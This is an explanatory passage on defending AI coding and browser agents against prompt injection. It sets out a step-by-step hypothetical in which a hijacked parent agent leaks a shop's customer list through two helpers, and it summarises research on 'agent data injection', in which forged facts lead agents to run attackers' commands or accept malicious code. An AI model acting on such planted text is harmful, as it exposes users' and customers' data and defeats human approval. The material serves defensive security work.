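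The effect of review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Trajectory Labs tested in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that review, which might do better.

None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on each model's attack success rate at about 0.4 per cent. But they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and counting each scenario once gives a more cautious limit of about 4 per cent.

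Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test therefore measures how well these attacks carry over to newer models, and is weaker evidence about attacks designed specifically for auto mode. In August 2026, an independent researcher defeated the protection in small trials.

### A hijacked parent with two narrow helpers

Suppose the print shop's owner hires a developer to replace the order form on her website. He uses Claude Code, whose parent agent has a shell, a password for the web host, and unrestricted network access. It also has two helpers, neither of which reads outside pages. The database helper can only read customer records, and the website helper can only publish files to the shop's site.

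The parent opens a guide to the new form on a public forum. Somebody has planted an instruction in the guide, and suppose that the parent follows it despite any warning. The attack could then go like this:

1. The parent asks the database helper for a list of customers, supposedly to test the new form.
2. The database helper returns the list, which is a normal task for it.
3. The parent asks the website helper to publish the list with the other new files.
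4. The attacker downloads it from the shop's site.

Both helpers stayed within their permissions, and neither read the hostile guide. Their narrow tool lists prevented the database helper from publishing anything and the website helper from opening the database. But the parent could call both, so it had their combined authority. It could also have published the list itself with the shell and the web host's password.

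Auto mode could stop this attack at several points. The classifier may reject either task before a helper starts, or block the publication because the developer never asked to make customer data public. A request for test data is harder to judge, since a developer replacing an order form might well need some. The attack succeeds if the classifier treats both steps as part of the developer's request.

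### Limits that the model can't change

Anthropic distinguishes permission modes, which determine whether Claude Code must ask before acting, from the sandbox and other isolation, which determine what an action can reach once it runs. Isolation still applies if an injection gets past both the agent and the classifier, but how much it helps depends on the limits the developer sets.

| Outside limit | What it prevents in the example | What the attacker may still manage |
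|---|---|---|
| A sandbox that confines shell commands to the project folder | Changes to other files on the developer's computer | Damage to the project, or publication through the website helper |
| Network rules that permit only a few sites | Sending the list directly to the attacker's server | Publication on the shop's own site, if the rules permit access to it |
| No credential for the live database | Any access to real customer records | Vandalism of the website |
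| No credential for publishing | Any change to the public website | Theft by another route, if the network rules leave one open |

The third row protects the customers best. If the developer connects the database helper to invented records, no instruction can make it return real ones. He can also keep the publishing password off the computer and upload the finished site himself. This takes a little more work, and invented records may not reveal every problem with the new form.

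A read-only credential for the live database would prevent an attacker from deleting records, but wouldn't prevent this theft. The limit also has to cover the helpers, since the parent can reach the database through them.

The sandbox has gaps too. Claude Code's built-in version covers shell commands, so it doesn't limit what a remote service does after a helper calls it. A sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. By default, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox if a rule or the current mode permits it, but a strict setting turns off these retries. A developer can get wider protection by running the whole program in a container or virtual machine and limiting the credentials inside it.

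Deny rules are more reliable than instructions in the conversation. If the developer writes "don't publish anything yet", the classifier treats this as a reason to block publication, but the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule stays in the settings, and ordinary software enforces it. But a general rule can't always distinguish a new order form from a stolen customer list, so limits written for each task, such as Progent's, could narrow the parent's authority further.

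### False facts without a new instruction

A hostile page can also cause harm while the agent keeps to the user's task. Choi, Kim and colleagues call this *agent data injection* in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026). The attacker writes text that the agent mistakes for a trusted record of, for example, who wrote a comment, what a button does, or whether a check has already taken place.

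The difference can be written as two formulas. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted facts supplied by the agent's own tools, *U* the outside text, and *A* the attacker's addition to that text. In an ordinary injection,

*F*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *F*(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*),

so the model *F* behaves almost as if the attacker had written part of its instructions. In agent data injection,

*F*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ *F*(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*),

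so the model behaves almost as if the attacker's claim were one of the trusted facts. For example, a developer might tell an agent to apply only a fix recommended by the project's maintainer. If the agent believes that the maintainer wrote a stranger's comment, it can run the stranger's command while doing exactly what the developer asked.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of attack on real products:

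- Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser clicked a button that the attacker had chosen, which could mean buying something by accident.
- Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran an attacker's command because they believed that a maintainer had recommended it.
- The same three coding agents accepted a malicious code change because they believed that they had already reviewed it.

The browser attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which labels the parts of a page with random codes that an attacker can't easily guess. Choi and colleagues reported the problems to all the affected vendors before submitting the paper. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged them.

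The product tests show that the attacks are possible. To measure how often they work, the researchers added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them with GPT-5.2. Against an agent without extra defences, 49.1 per cent of them succeeded, compared with 0.2 per cent of 935 ordinary injections. Training a model to refuse injected instructions evidently doesn't teach it to recognise forged data.

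| Defence | Success of data injection | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random labels on trusted data | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2, a detector trained on ordinary injections, flagged none of the 108 attacks. Strict CaMeL stopped them all by tracking where each value came from, but it completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks as the undefended agent. These results cover only one model, and newer models may be better at recognising forged facts.

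Choi and colleagues didn't test auto mode. Claude Code removes tool results from the input to auto mode's classifier, so the classifier would receive the developer's request for the maintainer's fix and the command the agent is trying to run, but not the forged comment that supposedly connects them. It couldn't discover the forgery, though it could still block the command under its general rules, which forbid downloading and running unknown code and merging a change that no person has approved.

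### Why approval prompts helped little

By default, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI asked the user before running the commands in these attacks. But the explanation beside each prompt was based on the same false claim that had fooled the agent, such as that the command was the maintainer's fix or that the code change had passed review. A user who trusted the explanation had no reason to refuse. In Claude in Chrome, by contrast, users saw only that the agent was asking to click something, not what it would click or why.

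Choi and colleagues based this conclusion on what the prompts displayed and did not measure how many people would approve them. Anthropic's testers approved most commands that were clearly dangerous, so people are unlikely to do better when a dangerous command comes with a plausible explanation.

Using a second model to decide when to involve a person didn't solve the problem either. In the AgentDojo test, a checking program called AlignmentCheck requested human review for 14 of the 108 attacks, but identified the false data as the cause in only one. Its explanations for the other 13 would have pointed the reviewer to the wrong problem.

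A developer can often discover the forgery by opening the original comment or code change outside the agent. This adds back some of the work the agent was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo. The code-hosting service can also require a person's approval before it accepts a change, and the agent can't remove that requirement unless it has a credential that allows it to. The approver still has to read the code, since the agent's summary may repeat the attacker's false claim.
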